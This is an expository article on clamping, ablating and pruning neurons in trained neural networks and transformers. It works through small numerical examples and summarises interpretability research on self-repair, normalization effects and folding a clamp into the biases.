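# Clamping and Ablating Neurons in Trained Neural Networks

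## What does it mean to clamp a neuron?

Clamping a neuron in a trained neural network means replacing the value it computes with a constant while the rest of the network runs as before. Researchers mostly do this to find out what the neuron contributes. For instance, they hold it at zero and measure how much worse the network performs. Some also use clamping to steer the network's behaviour. It takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the network's learned parameters.

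### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

A neuron, or unit, is one small computing element. It takes in several numbers x_1 to x_n, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds one further number, the bias:

z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

It then applies a fixed function φ, the nonlinearity, and outputs a = φ(z). The number a is the neuron's activation for that input, and z is its pre-activation. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. A clamp acts on the activations, which vary with the input.

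A layer is a group of neurons that compute in parallel from the same inputs. Its outputs are the inputs to the next layer, and running the network from the first layer to the last is called the forward pass. Everything computed from a neuron's activation, directly or through other neurons, is downstream of that neuron. Convolutional networks, which process images, apply one set of weights at every location in the image to produce a grid of activations called a feature map. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit.

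CS 221M's *interventions*, a set of lecture slides on editing activations, contains a network small enough to follow by hand. The network returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its first layer has four neurons (A to D), its second has two (E and F), and its output is the sum of E and F. All biases are zero. The table gives each value for x = 3 and y = 5, first in an ordinary forward pass and then with neuron B clamped at zero.

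| Neuron | Computes | Ordinary run | B clamped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x − y) | 0 | 0 |
| B | ReLU(y − x) | 2 | 0 |
| C | ReLU(x) | 3 | 3 |
| D | ReLU(y) | 5 | 5 |
| E | ReLU(D − 100A) | 5 | 5 |
| F | ReLU(C − 100B) | 0 | 3 |
| Output | E + F | 5 | 8 |

Without the clamp, B is positive because y is larger than x, and the weight of −100 from B to F keeps x out of the sum. Clamping B to zero lets x into the sum, and the network returns 8. When x = 8 and y = 2, B is already zero, so the clamp has no effect.

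### Neurons in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes a wide layer of neurons from the vector at that position, typically four times as many as the vector has dimensions, and projects their activations back to the vector's original size. When researchers speak of clamping a neuron in a language model, they usually mean one of these MLP neurons.

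Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it. An MLP neuron multiplies its output weights, which form a fixed vector, by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

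Before a layer computes anything from the stream, the transformer normalizes it by rescaling a copy of the vector to a standard size. Layer normalization, the classic version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, clamping one neuron can slightly change the scale of everything the next layer takes in. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because it complicates the algebra, and remark that adjacent weights can absorb all of it except this variable scaling.

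### The formal definition

Let a_j(x) be the activation of neuron j on input x. In the ordinary network a_j(x) = φ(z_j(x)). A clamp at the constant c puts a different rule in its place:

a_j(x) = c for every input x

Every other neuron keeps its rule, and every weight and bias keeps its trained value, even the weights into neuron j, which no longer have any effect.

Clamping a neuron is an example of what research on causality calls a hard intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a neural network as a causal model, a set of variables each with a mechanism that computes it from the others. They define a hard intervention as replacing the chosen variable's mechanism with a constant function and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Clamping the activation a_j to the constant c is usually written do(a_j := c), after Judea Pearl's "do" operator. The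 neuron's inputs no longer affect it, but it still affects everything downstream.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a numerical example. On the input [0, 1], a small network computes the intermediate values h_1 = −0.34 and h_2 = 0.94 and outputs −1.2. Holding h_1 at 1.34 without changing the input raises the output to 0.48. The output and h_1 both increase by 1.68, and the network's answer changes from "false" to "true" because the output is now positive.

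The "do" matters because setting a neuron to a value is different from waiting for inputs on which it has that value. When we give the network in the table pairs of different whole numbers from 1 to 100, B is zero exactly when x is the larger number, and the output is correct on all of those inputs. By observation alone, we would never see B at zero together with a wrong answer. Clamping B to zero on the input (3, 5) produces a wrong answer, because B is then zero while y exceeds x, which never happens in an ordinary forward pass. The clamp therefore lets us conclude that F depends on B to exclude x, and not just that B and the answer are related.

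Geiger and colleagues point out that a hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism entirely, so it cannot isolate a quantity that a network spreads across overlapping groups of neurons. If three neurons jointly encode two concepts, clamping any one of them may disturb both. They therefore generalize from replacing mechanisms to editing them. In suitable cases, such an edit amounts to a hard intervention on a new set of variables, such as directions in activation space.

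### What a full description of a clamp includes

The description "We set neuron 512 to zero" is incomplete. The choice of constant affects the result, but a reader also needs to know where in the computation the clamp is applied and when.

The experimenter can clamp either the activation a_j or the pre-activation z_j. Holding z_j at k has the same effect as holding a_j at φ(k). For a ReLU, φ(0) = 0, so clamping either one to zero has the same effect. For a sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, a pre-activation of zero gives an activation of 0.5, and most readers would not call that neuron silenced. Some activation clamps have no pre-activation equivalent. For example, no pre-activation makes a ReLU output −1, but a clamp placed after the nonlinearity can insert that value.

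A description of a clamp also needs to specify which token positions it covers. A transformer applies the same MLP at every position, so each neuron has one activation per token. A clamp may hold all of these activations, only the one at the last token, or only those at a particular name. During text generation, each new token adds a position, so the experimenter has to decide whether the clamp covers the prompt, the generated text or both. A clamp at one position can also affect the output at later positions, because attention layers carry information forward.

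Strictly, a clamp applies to every input, but in practice an experimenter may apply it only to some, such as prompts that a filter has flagged. The neuron is then clamped during each flagged run but is not constant across inputs, because its activation depends on whether the filter flagged the prompt. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that clamping a neuron on every input is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the next layer's biases. This equivalence no longer holds when the clamp applies only to some inputs.

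Many recent language models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, g and u, and outputs the product φ(g) × u, where φ(g) is the gate. Under the definition, clamping the neuron means holding this product at c. Holding the gate at a nonzero constant does not clamp the neuron, because the output still varies with u. For example, if the gate is held at 1, the output is u. Holding the gate at zero is equivalent to clamping the neuron at zero, because the product is then zero for any u.

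### Clip, ablation and pruning

Clipping leaves an activation unchanged if it is inside a chosen range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end of that range. With a range of 0 to 1, an activation of 0.4 stays at 0.4 and an activation of 3 becomes 1. This function is called "clamp" in PyTorch, a neural network library, and "clip" in NumPy, a numerical computing library. A clipped neuron still responds to its inputs while its activation is within the range. Clipping is what Geiger and colleagues call a soft intervention, which replaces a mechanism with another function that need not be constant. It clamps the neuron to a fixed value only if the two ends of the range are the same number.

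Ablation means replacing a component's output so that it no longer carries information about the input, usually to measure how much the component matters. The component may be a neuron, an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) or a whole layer, and the replacement doesn't have to be a constant.

Pruning permanently deletes weights, or whole neurons, heads or channels, usually to make a network smaller. It changes the stored network, whereas a clamp lasts only as long as the experimenter applies it.

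"Clamp" describes a mechanism and "ablation" mainly describes a purpose, so one operation can be both. For example, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablate a unit by clamping its activity to a fixed value in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Holding a neuron at a very high value to see what behaviour it brings out is clamping for a different purpose. Replacing a neuron's activation with one from a randomly drawn input, a new one each time, ablates the neuron without clamping it.

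### Where the words come from

"Ablation" comes from a Latin word for "carried away" and entered computing from brain research. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and inferred each part's function from what the animal could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with bringing the term to AI, in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Ablation is a somewhat cleaner experiment in a network than in a brain. A brain lesion is irreversible, and inserting the instrument does damage of its own, so experimenters compare lesioned animals with others that received a "sham" lesion, where the instrument is inserted but does nothing further. In a network, the experimenter can undo the ablation and run the same input again. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*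 (2018) adds that the experimenter can record how every neuron responds to any ablation.

Physiologists used the term "clamp" before it appeared in machine learning. Kenneth Cole and George Marmont developed the voltage clamp in 1947 to study the giant axon of the squid, according to *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique*. Halliwell, Plant and colleagues explain in *Voltage clamp techniques* that a feedback amplifier compares the voltage across a cell membrane with a commanded value and passes current to remove the difference. The total current is the ionic current I_i, which flows through the membrane's channels, plus C dV/dt, which charges the membrane. Once the voltage V is steady, the second term is zero, so the measured current is the ionic current.

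Clamping an artificial neuron partly resembles voltage clamping in physiology. The physiologist measures the current at the clamped membrane, while the researcher who clamps an artificial neuron looks at the effects downstream. An amplifier also holds the voltage only approximately, with an error that shrinks as its gain rises, whereas software sets the neuron's value to exactly c.

The word "clamp" was in use in machine learning by 1985, when Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* described units "externally forced or 'clamped'" into particular states. The quotation marks suggest that the word was borrowed. A Boltzmann machine is a network of on-off units joined by two-way links, in which each unit switches on or off with a probability that depends on its neighbours. During training, data enter the network by clamping only the "visible" units, and the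 remaining, "hidden" units settle into states that fit. The learning rule changes the weight between two linked units in proportion to the difference between how often they are on together under this clamping and how often they are on together when the network runs freely. In interpretability research, clamping has nearly the opposite role, because it is typically applied to a hidden neuron and cuts that neuron off from the data.

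Usage has since loosened. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also counts replacing an activation with its mean or with a value from another prompt as clamping, and even includes steering at a fixed strength, which pushes activations in a chosen direction. Readers of recent papers should check whether the word means holding one neuron at a constant value or includes these other operations.

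## What does a clamped neuron change in the rest of the network?

A clamp affects the rest of the network only through the neuron's outgoing weights. Let w_kj be the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer. Holding a_j at c shifts the pre-activation of k by

Δz_k(x) = w_kj × (c − a_j(x))

The constant c is the same for every input, but the neuron's normal activation a_j(x) varies, so the shift varies too. On an input where the neuron already outputs c, clamping changes nothing. Clamping an MLP neuron in a transformer follows the same rule, except that it shifts the residual stream by (c − a_j(x)) times the neuron's vector of output weights. The later effects depend on how later neurons respond, particularly on which ones the shift turns on or off.

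### A worked example

The following network has two inputs, two layers of ReLU neurons and one output.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 1), h2 = ReLU(x2)

u = ReLU(2h1 − h2 − 3), v = ReLU(−h1 + 3h2)

y = u − v

The table gives u, v and y for three inputs, first in an ordinary run and then with h1 clamped at three different values.

| | A: (0, 3) | B: (2, 1) | C: (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 in the ordinary run | 1 | 3 | 5 |
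| Ordinary run | u = 0, v = 8, **y = −8** | u = 2, v = 0, **y = 2** | u = 5, v = 1, **y = 4** |
| h1 held at 0 | u = 0, v = 9, **y = −9** | u = 0, v = 3, **y = −3** | u = 0, v = 6, **y = −6** |
| h1 held at 3 | u = 0, v = 6, **y = −6** | u = 2, v = 0, **y = 2** | u = 1, v = 3, **y = −2** |
| h1 held at 6 | u = 6, v = 3, **y = 3** | u = 8, v = 0, **y = 8** | u = 7, v = 0, **y = 7** |

The weights out of h1 are 2 (to u) and −1 (to v). Holding h1 at 0 has the same effect here as deleting those two weights. It lowers the pre-activation of u by 2 on A, 6 on B and 10 on C, and raises the pre-activation of v by 1, 3 and 5. This turns u off on B and C, and turns v on for B. With u off everywhere, the output is −3h2, and C, which normally has the highest output, drops below B.

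Holding h1 at 3, its mean over the three inputs, turns nothing on or off. The output for B doesn't change, because h1 is already 3 there, but the output for A rises by 2 and the output for C falls by 6. The mean output therefore falls from about −0.67 to −2, even though the mean of h1 is unchanged.

The value 6 is outside the range of h1 on these inputs, which is 1 to 5. Clamping h1 to 6 turns u on for A and v off for C. The output for A rises from −8 to 3, a much larger change than either of the other clamps produces on that input.

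### Estimating the effect from the gradient

To measure the effect of clamping each neuron exactly, an experimenter has to run the network again for every neuron. A cheaper method uses the gradient ∂y/∂a_j, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, yields this rate for every neuron at once. The first-order estimate multiplies it by the size of the change:

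Δy ≈ (c − a_j) × ∂y/∂a_j

When the replacement value comes from another input, researchers call this method attribution patching.

In the example network, the gradient of y with respect to h1 is 1 on A, where only v is on, and 3 on C, where both u and v are on. Holding h1 at its mean shifted the mean output because these slopes differ. On B, v is exactly at its threshold. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, which gives a gradient of 2 on B. The next table compares the estimated change in y with the actual change.

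| h1 held at | A: estimate / actual | B: estimate / actual | C: estimate / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 / −1 | −6 / −5 | −15 / −10 |
| 3 | +2 / +2 | 0 / 0 | −6 / −6 |
| 6 | +5 / +11 | +6 / +6 | +3 / +3 |

The estimate is exact as long as no later neuron crosses its threshold as the clamped neuron's value changes from a_j to c. On C, lowering h1 from 5 turns u off once h1 reaches 2.5. Below that, y falls by 1 per unit of h1 instead of 3, so the estimate of −15 overstates the drop. On A, the estimate is too small, because raising h1 past 3 turns u on, and u then adds 6 to the output. The gradient on A misses this contribution because a ReLU that is off has a slope of zero, however much it would contribute when on.

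Real networks have attention, normalization, and smoother nonlinearities than the ReLU, so the error builds up gradually instead of starting at a threshold. The same two conditions still make the estimate unreliable: c is far from the ordinary activation, and later components are inactive in the ordinary run. Researchers therefore often use gradients to pick candidates, then test them with actual interventions.

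### Direct and indirect effects

In the example network, h1 can influence y only through u and v. Holding h1 at 0 on input C lowers y by 10, because u falls from 5 to 0 and v rises from 1 to 6. Suppose the network also added h1 directly to its output, so that y = h1 + u − v. The same clamp would then lower y by a further 5, regardless of u and v. This 5 is the clamp's direct effect, and the 10 that comes through u and v is its indirect effect.

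*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total, direct and indirect effects of a clamp for any network. The total effect is the output under the clamp minus the ordinary output. The direct effect is the change in output when the experimenter clamps the neuron but holds everything else between it and the output at its ordinary value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the experimenter leaves the neuron alone but gives everything between it and the output the values they would take under the clamp.

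Every MLP neuron in a transformer has a direct path to the output because it adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. If r is the neuron's vector of output weights and e_t is the unembedding vector for token t, the direct effect of the clamp on that token's logit is

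(c − a_j) × (r · e_t) / σ

Here σ is the divisor in the final normalization, held at its ordinary value, and e_t includes the learned scale. With σ fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. McGrath and colleagues note that only components at the token position where the model makes its prediction have a direct effect. A clamp at an earlier token can affect that prediction only through at least one attention head.

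The distinction matters because a total effect can be zero for two different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a small model in which a component x normally copies an input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the contribution of a later component. If f always equals −x, the output is always zero because f cancels x. If f is 0 when x equals u, and u when x is set to 0, the output is u in both conditions because f replaces what x no longer contributes. Measuring only the total effect of setting x to 0 would show no change in either case.

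A neuron may also matter mainly through its indirect effect. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, looked for neurons in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, that influence which number it picks when a prompt asks for any number in a range. They ranked neurons by a gradient estimate of their effect on the whole number, which includes effects through later layers, and by their direct effect on the first digit alone. The neuron they went on to study ranked first on the gradient estimate and 31st on the direct score. Because the two scores measured different outputs, the gap in rank isn't due only to the difference between direct and indirect effects.

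### Normalization

Since all entries of the residual stream share one divisor, a large clamped value can shrink the contributions of every other component. RMSNorm, the version of normalization in Llama models, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides a vector z of d entries by its root mean square,

σ = √((z_1² + … + z_d²) / d)

and then applies a learned scale. Consider a stream with four entries and a learned scale of 1. Other components have written (1, 1, 1, 0) to it, and a neuron adds its activation to the last entry.

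| Neuron's activation | Divisor σ | First three entries after normalization | Last entry after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.15 each | 0 |
| 1 (ordinary) | 1.00 | 1.00 each | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.07 | 0.20 each | 1.97 |
| 100 | 50.01 | 0.02 each | 2.00 |

Holding the neuron at 10 shrinks the other three normalized entries to a fifth of their ordinary size, although the neuron writes nothing to them. A later neuron that computes ReLU(first entry − 0.5) outputs 0.5 in the ordinary run and 0 under this clamp. Raising the constant from 10 to 100 hardly increases the neuron's own normalized entry, which can't exceed 2, the square root of the number of entries, so almost all of the additional effect comes from shrinking the other entries. Since the clamped value stays in the stream, every later layer divides by the same large number unless some layer writes an opposing vector. In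 a real model the stream has thousands of entries, so one neuron needs a much larger value to dominate the divisor.

Holding the neuron at 0 does the opposite: the divisor falls and the other entries grow by 15%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to the output when nothing but the final normalization responds to an ablation. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect, then

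Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For example, a component might contribute 0.5 to a token's logit of 10. If removing the component makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the 0.51 decrease.

Rushing and Nanda measured how often the divisor shrank when they replaced the output of an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its mean, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. Their explanation is that a head that strongly favours the right token usually points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector.

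### From one token to later tokens

A clamp at one token can affect what a transformer computes at later tokens in two ways, through attention and through the text itself.

At every position, each attention layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens to weight their values, then adds up the weighted values. Clamping an MLP neuron in layer 29 at one position changes the residual stream there from layer 29 onward, and therefore the keys and values there from layer 30 onward. Earlier positions don't change, because attention in these models uses only the current and earlier positions. During generation, the model caches keys and values instead of recomputing them, so the changed ones can still affect later tokens after the clamp is removed.

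Huang and Liu demonstrated this with the neuron from their search, which is in layer 29 of 36. When asked to pick an integer between 1 and 30, the model answered 17. They then raised the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04 at the last position before the answer, which on a single prompt amounts to clamping it at that value, and the model answered 15. Both answers start with the digit 1, and they removed the intervention before the model processed that digit. The text up to that point was the same in both runs, so the edit could only have affected the second digit through the cached keys and values from the edited position.

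Swapping cache entries between the runs confirmed this. Swapping all the keys and values that the edit had changed, in layers 30 to 35, reproduced the other run exactly. Swapping only those in layers 32 and 33 moved the balance between the digits 7 and 5 by about 68% of the full difference. In those two layers, the values alone accounted for about 54% and the keys alone for about 14%, so the information that attention copied forward mattered more here than which positions it attended to.

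The switch from 17 to 15 is unusual. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of eighteen on which an intervention changed the most probable answer. Before the intervention, 17 and 15 were almost tied. A clamp can also influence the computation at later tokens without changing the output text. On a reworded prompt where 17 led by a wide margin, a slightly stronger edit still shifted the odds toward 15 at the second digit, but the answer remained 17.

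Once the clamp changes a word in the output, layers before the clamped one also compute something different, because the model processes the new token from the first layer up. The clamped and unclamped runs now have different texts as input, so they can drift further apart even if the experimenter removes the clamp. If the clamp stays on throughout generation, it acts on every new token while attention also carries forward its effects on earlier ones, and at a high enough clamp value the text collapses.

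### Self-repair

Removing a component that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit often lowers that logit by less than 0.5, even though later components could also depend on the removed one. This happens because later components change their output in ways that offset part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

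The early evidence comes from ablations of attention layers and heads. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token.

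In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused a later attention layer, layer 20, to increase its contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push the preferred token's logit down, also pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the self-repair was not simply a product of dropout.

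Rushing and Nanda then asked whether self-repair also occurs for single attention heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of The Pile, its training data, and repeated the measurement in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it rarely made up for the full loss in effect, and it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit of the correct next token even rose after the ablation. By their estimate, the final normalization alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values of the ratio on individual tokens.

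Individual MLP neurons accounted for another part of the self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons account for much of it at any one token. In Llama-7B, where the final layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

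#### Backups or counterweights?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* and *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, both from 2026, describe the components behind self-repair in different terms. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong, Lu and colleagues, calls them dormant backups, which begin to matter when another component fails. It uses a well-studied task in which GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name, and the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.

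These backups are a hard case for the gradient estimate, much like neuron u on input A of the example network. Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores find the eight backups among 141 heads, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Two gradient-based scores computed on the intact model reached 0.650 and 0.665. Ranking heads by how much their own ablation effect grew once the three main heads were removed reached 0.941. A gradient score that also compared the model with and without the main heads reached 0.938, so the improvement came from measuring the later heads both before and after the intervention, not from avoiding gradients.

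*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the compensating components are not dormant backups. Its evidence comes from clamping single MLP neurons in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

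The paper expresses any clamp on such a neuron as a dose. If the neuron outputs a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and a clamp at the value c has the dose

λ = 2(m − c) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. Clamping to the same constant can give different doses on different prompts. If a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner, clamping it at 0 on the true statement is a dose of −1. If it outputs 6 on the true statement and 5 on the false one, the same clamp is a dose of −11.

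The experimenters varied the dose and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with the dose, and roughly linearly between −1 and 1. This suggests that these units were already responding to the neuron before the clamp, because a unit held in reserve would have stayed flat until the signal fell below some level and then switched on. In 52 of the 68 cases, the unit worked against the neuron, so weakening the neuron's signal also weakened the opposition. The paper calls these units counterweights. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, so the linear trend can't be used to predict the effects of clamps far outside a neuron's natural range.

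The two accounts may describe the same components. In the straight-line model, a unit's contribution is a fixed part plus a part that depends on the dose. If the two parts nearly cancel in the ordinary run, the unit looks idle but still responds to the clamp. The paper also tested the GPT-2 Small heads, and seven of the ten that its intervention could reach fit this model, all as counterweights.

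Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments, and played a much smaller role than in Rushing and Nanda's. This is probably partly because removing a component often shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar statement doesn't necessarily do so.

#### Repair in larger models

How much a network repairs depends on its size, at least for the task of completing "Mary and John". Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the outcome of an ablation exactly into its parts:

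harm at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − change in final normalization

Some heads normally lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten most important name-retrieving heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. This reduced suppression contributed 0.32, other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed nearly all of the rest.

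They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Since the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, they used an equal loss of 0.5 logits for each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the full loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its starting point. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained. The small model normally applies about 1.1 logits of suppression, so it has much more to release than the large one, which applies only 0.2. A second model family, OPT, showed the same trend. An experimenter who clamps part of a small model and sees little change can't assume that a larger model would change as little.

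#### Correction between neighbouring layers

Something similar to self-repair also happens in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

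To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, researchers scaled the earlier layer's output up and down. As they increased the output to twice its normal size, the later layer's correction grew almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing one, most clearly in early layers. They caution that removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this reversal may have a different cause from the ordinary correction.

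The gradient estimate extends to whole layers through the Jacobian J, a matrix that predicts how a layer's output changes when its input changes by a small vector Δ. The layer adds about JΔ to the stream, so the total change after it is about Δ + JΔ. If JΔ = −Δ, the layer cancels the change completely. Patrawala and colleagues used a symmetrized version of J to examine the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, many of these directions had a value near −1, and a smaller group had a value near 0.5, which means that the next layer amplified them. A clamp that pushes the stream along a cancelled direction may therefore lose most of its effect one layer later, while an equally large push along an amplified direction grows.

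GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models show no such opposition between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 still self-repairs, so correction between neighbours can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

### How clamping one layer changes the effect of another

If later layers respond to one another as well as to the clamped neuron, the effect of each one depends on how the others are allowed to change. Huang and Liu tested this by clamping the outputs of whole MLP layers in Qwen3-4B. Continuing from the experiment with 17 and 15, they replaced either the output of head 26 in attention layer 33 or the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads. The two changes had nearly the same direct effect on the balance between the digits 7 and 5, but by the end of the network, replacing head 26's output had shifted that balance about 4.5 times as far as replacing the others.

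The experimenters then held the outputs of the last two MLP layers, 34 and 35, at the values recorded without either change. The gap between the two effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats, so most of it had come from how these two layers responded. A nat is a unit of log-odds, and a shift of 0.01 nats changes the odds by about 1%. This clamp differs from holding a neuron at one constant for all inputs, because the held values were vectors recorded on the same prompt and the clamp covered a single token.

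On another prompt, they worked out how the response of the MLP in layer 34 changed the effect of the 31 heads, with the MLP in layer 35 either free to respond or clamped. Layer 34's response increased the effect by 0.0106 nats when layer 35 was free and reduced it by 0.0118 nats when layer 35 was clamped. The part of layer 34's response that passed through the MLP in layer 35 therefore increased the heads' effect by enough to outweigh the reduction from the rest.

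The evidence for the reversal is thin. It comes from a single prompt, the odds shifted by only about 1%, and the model answered 17 in every run. Huang and Liu also calculated the figures for the separate layers from saved activations instead of rerunning the model with one layer clamped. But one such case is enough to show that a layer need not always raise or always lower the odds of an answer. Whether layer 34 helped or hindered here depended on whether the experimenter had left layer 35 free to respond.

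## How does clamping a neuron differ from pruning weights?

In the example network, clamping h1 at 0 gave the same outputs as deleting h1's two outgoing weights. Other deletions are equivalent to clamping at a different constant, and some are not equivalent to any clamp.

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. If the weight w_kj connects neuron j to neuron k, pruning it removes the term w_kj × a_j from k's pre-activation, where a_j is j's activation. Clamping j at zero would remove the same term, but it would also remove j's input to every other neuron, which pruning this one weight leaves in place.

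### Deleting the weights around one neuron

The table shows the example network's output when we delete different weights around h1. The inputs are still A = (0, 3), B = (2, 1) and C = (4, 2).

| Deleted | A | B | C | Equivalent clamp on h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | 2 | 4 | none |
| Both weights out of h1 | −9 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| The weight into h1 | −8 | −2 | −5 | 1 |
| The weight into h1 and its bias | −9 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
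| Only the weight from h1 to u | −8 | 0 | −1 | none |
| Only the weight from h1 to v | −9 | −1 | −1 | none |

Deleting all of a neuron's outgoing weights is equivalent to clamping it at zero, whatever the network's nonlinearity, because either way the neuron contributes nothing downstream. Deleting all of its incoming weights holds it constant at φ(b), the value its bias alone produces. For h1, this is ReLU(1) = 1.

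If we delete the bias too, the constant is φ(0). A sigmoid neuron with no inputs and no bias still outputs 0.5, so it adds half of each outgoing weight to the next layer. To silence such a neuron by deleting weights, we have to delete the outgoing ones.

No clamp is equivalent to deleting only the weight from h1 to u. To match the deletion's output of −8 on input A, we would have to hold h1 at 1, but that gives −2 on input B, where the deletion gives 0. The deletion removes h1's effect on u but lets v keep receiving h1's ordinary value, and no single constant can do both. The same is usually true when we delete only some of a neuron's many incoming weights, because its activation still varies with the rest.

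### Folding a clamp into the bias

A clamp at a nonzero constant can also become a permanent deletion, provided that we adjust the next layer's biases. Suppose the next layer computes Wa + b, where a is the vector of activations and W_j is the column of weights out of neuron j. When a_j is held at c, the neuron contributes the same vector c·W_j on every input. We can add this vector to the bias,

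b′ = b + c·W_j

and then delete neuron j with all its incoming and outgoing weights. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that the resulting smaller layer gives the same output as the clamped one for any values of the other neurons. For several clamped neurons, the contributions simply add up.

In the example network, the weights out of h1 are 2 and −1. For c = 3, the bias of u goes from −3 to −3 + 3 × 2 = 3, and the bias of v goes from 0 to −3. The network is now

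u = ReLU(3 − h2), v = ReLU(3h2 − 3), y = u − v

and its outputs are −6, 2 and −2, the same as with h1 held at 3. The input x1 no longer plays any role. Folding is exact in the sense that the smaller network matches the clamped one. It doesn't bring either of them closer to the original network.

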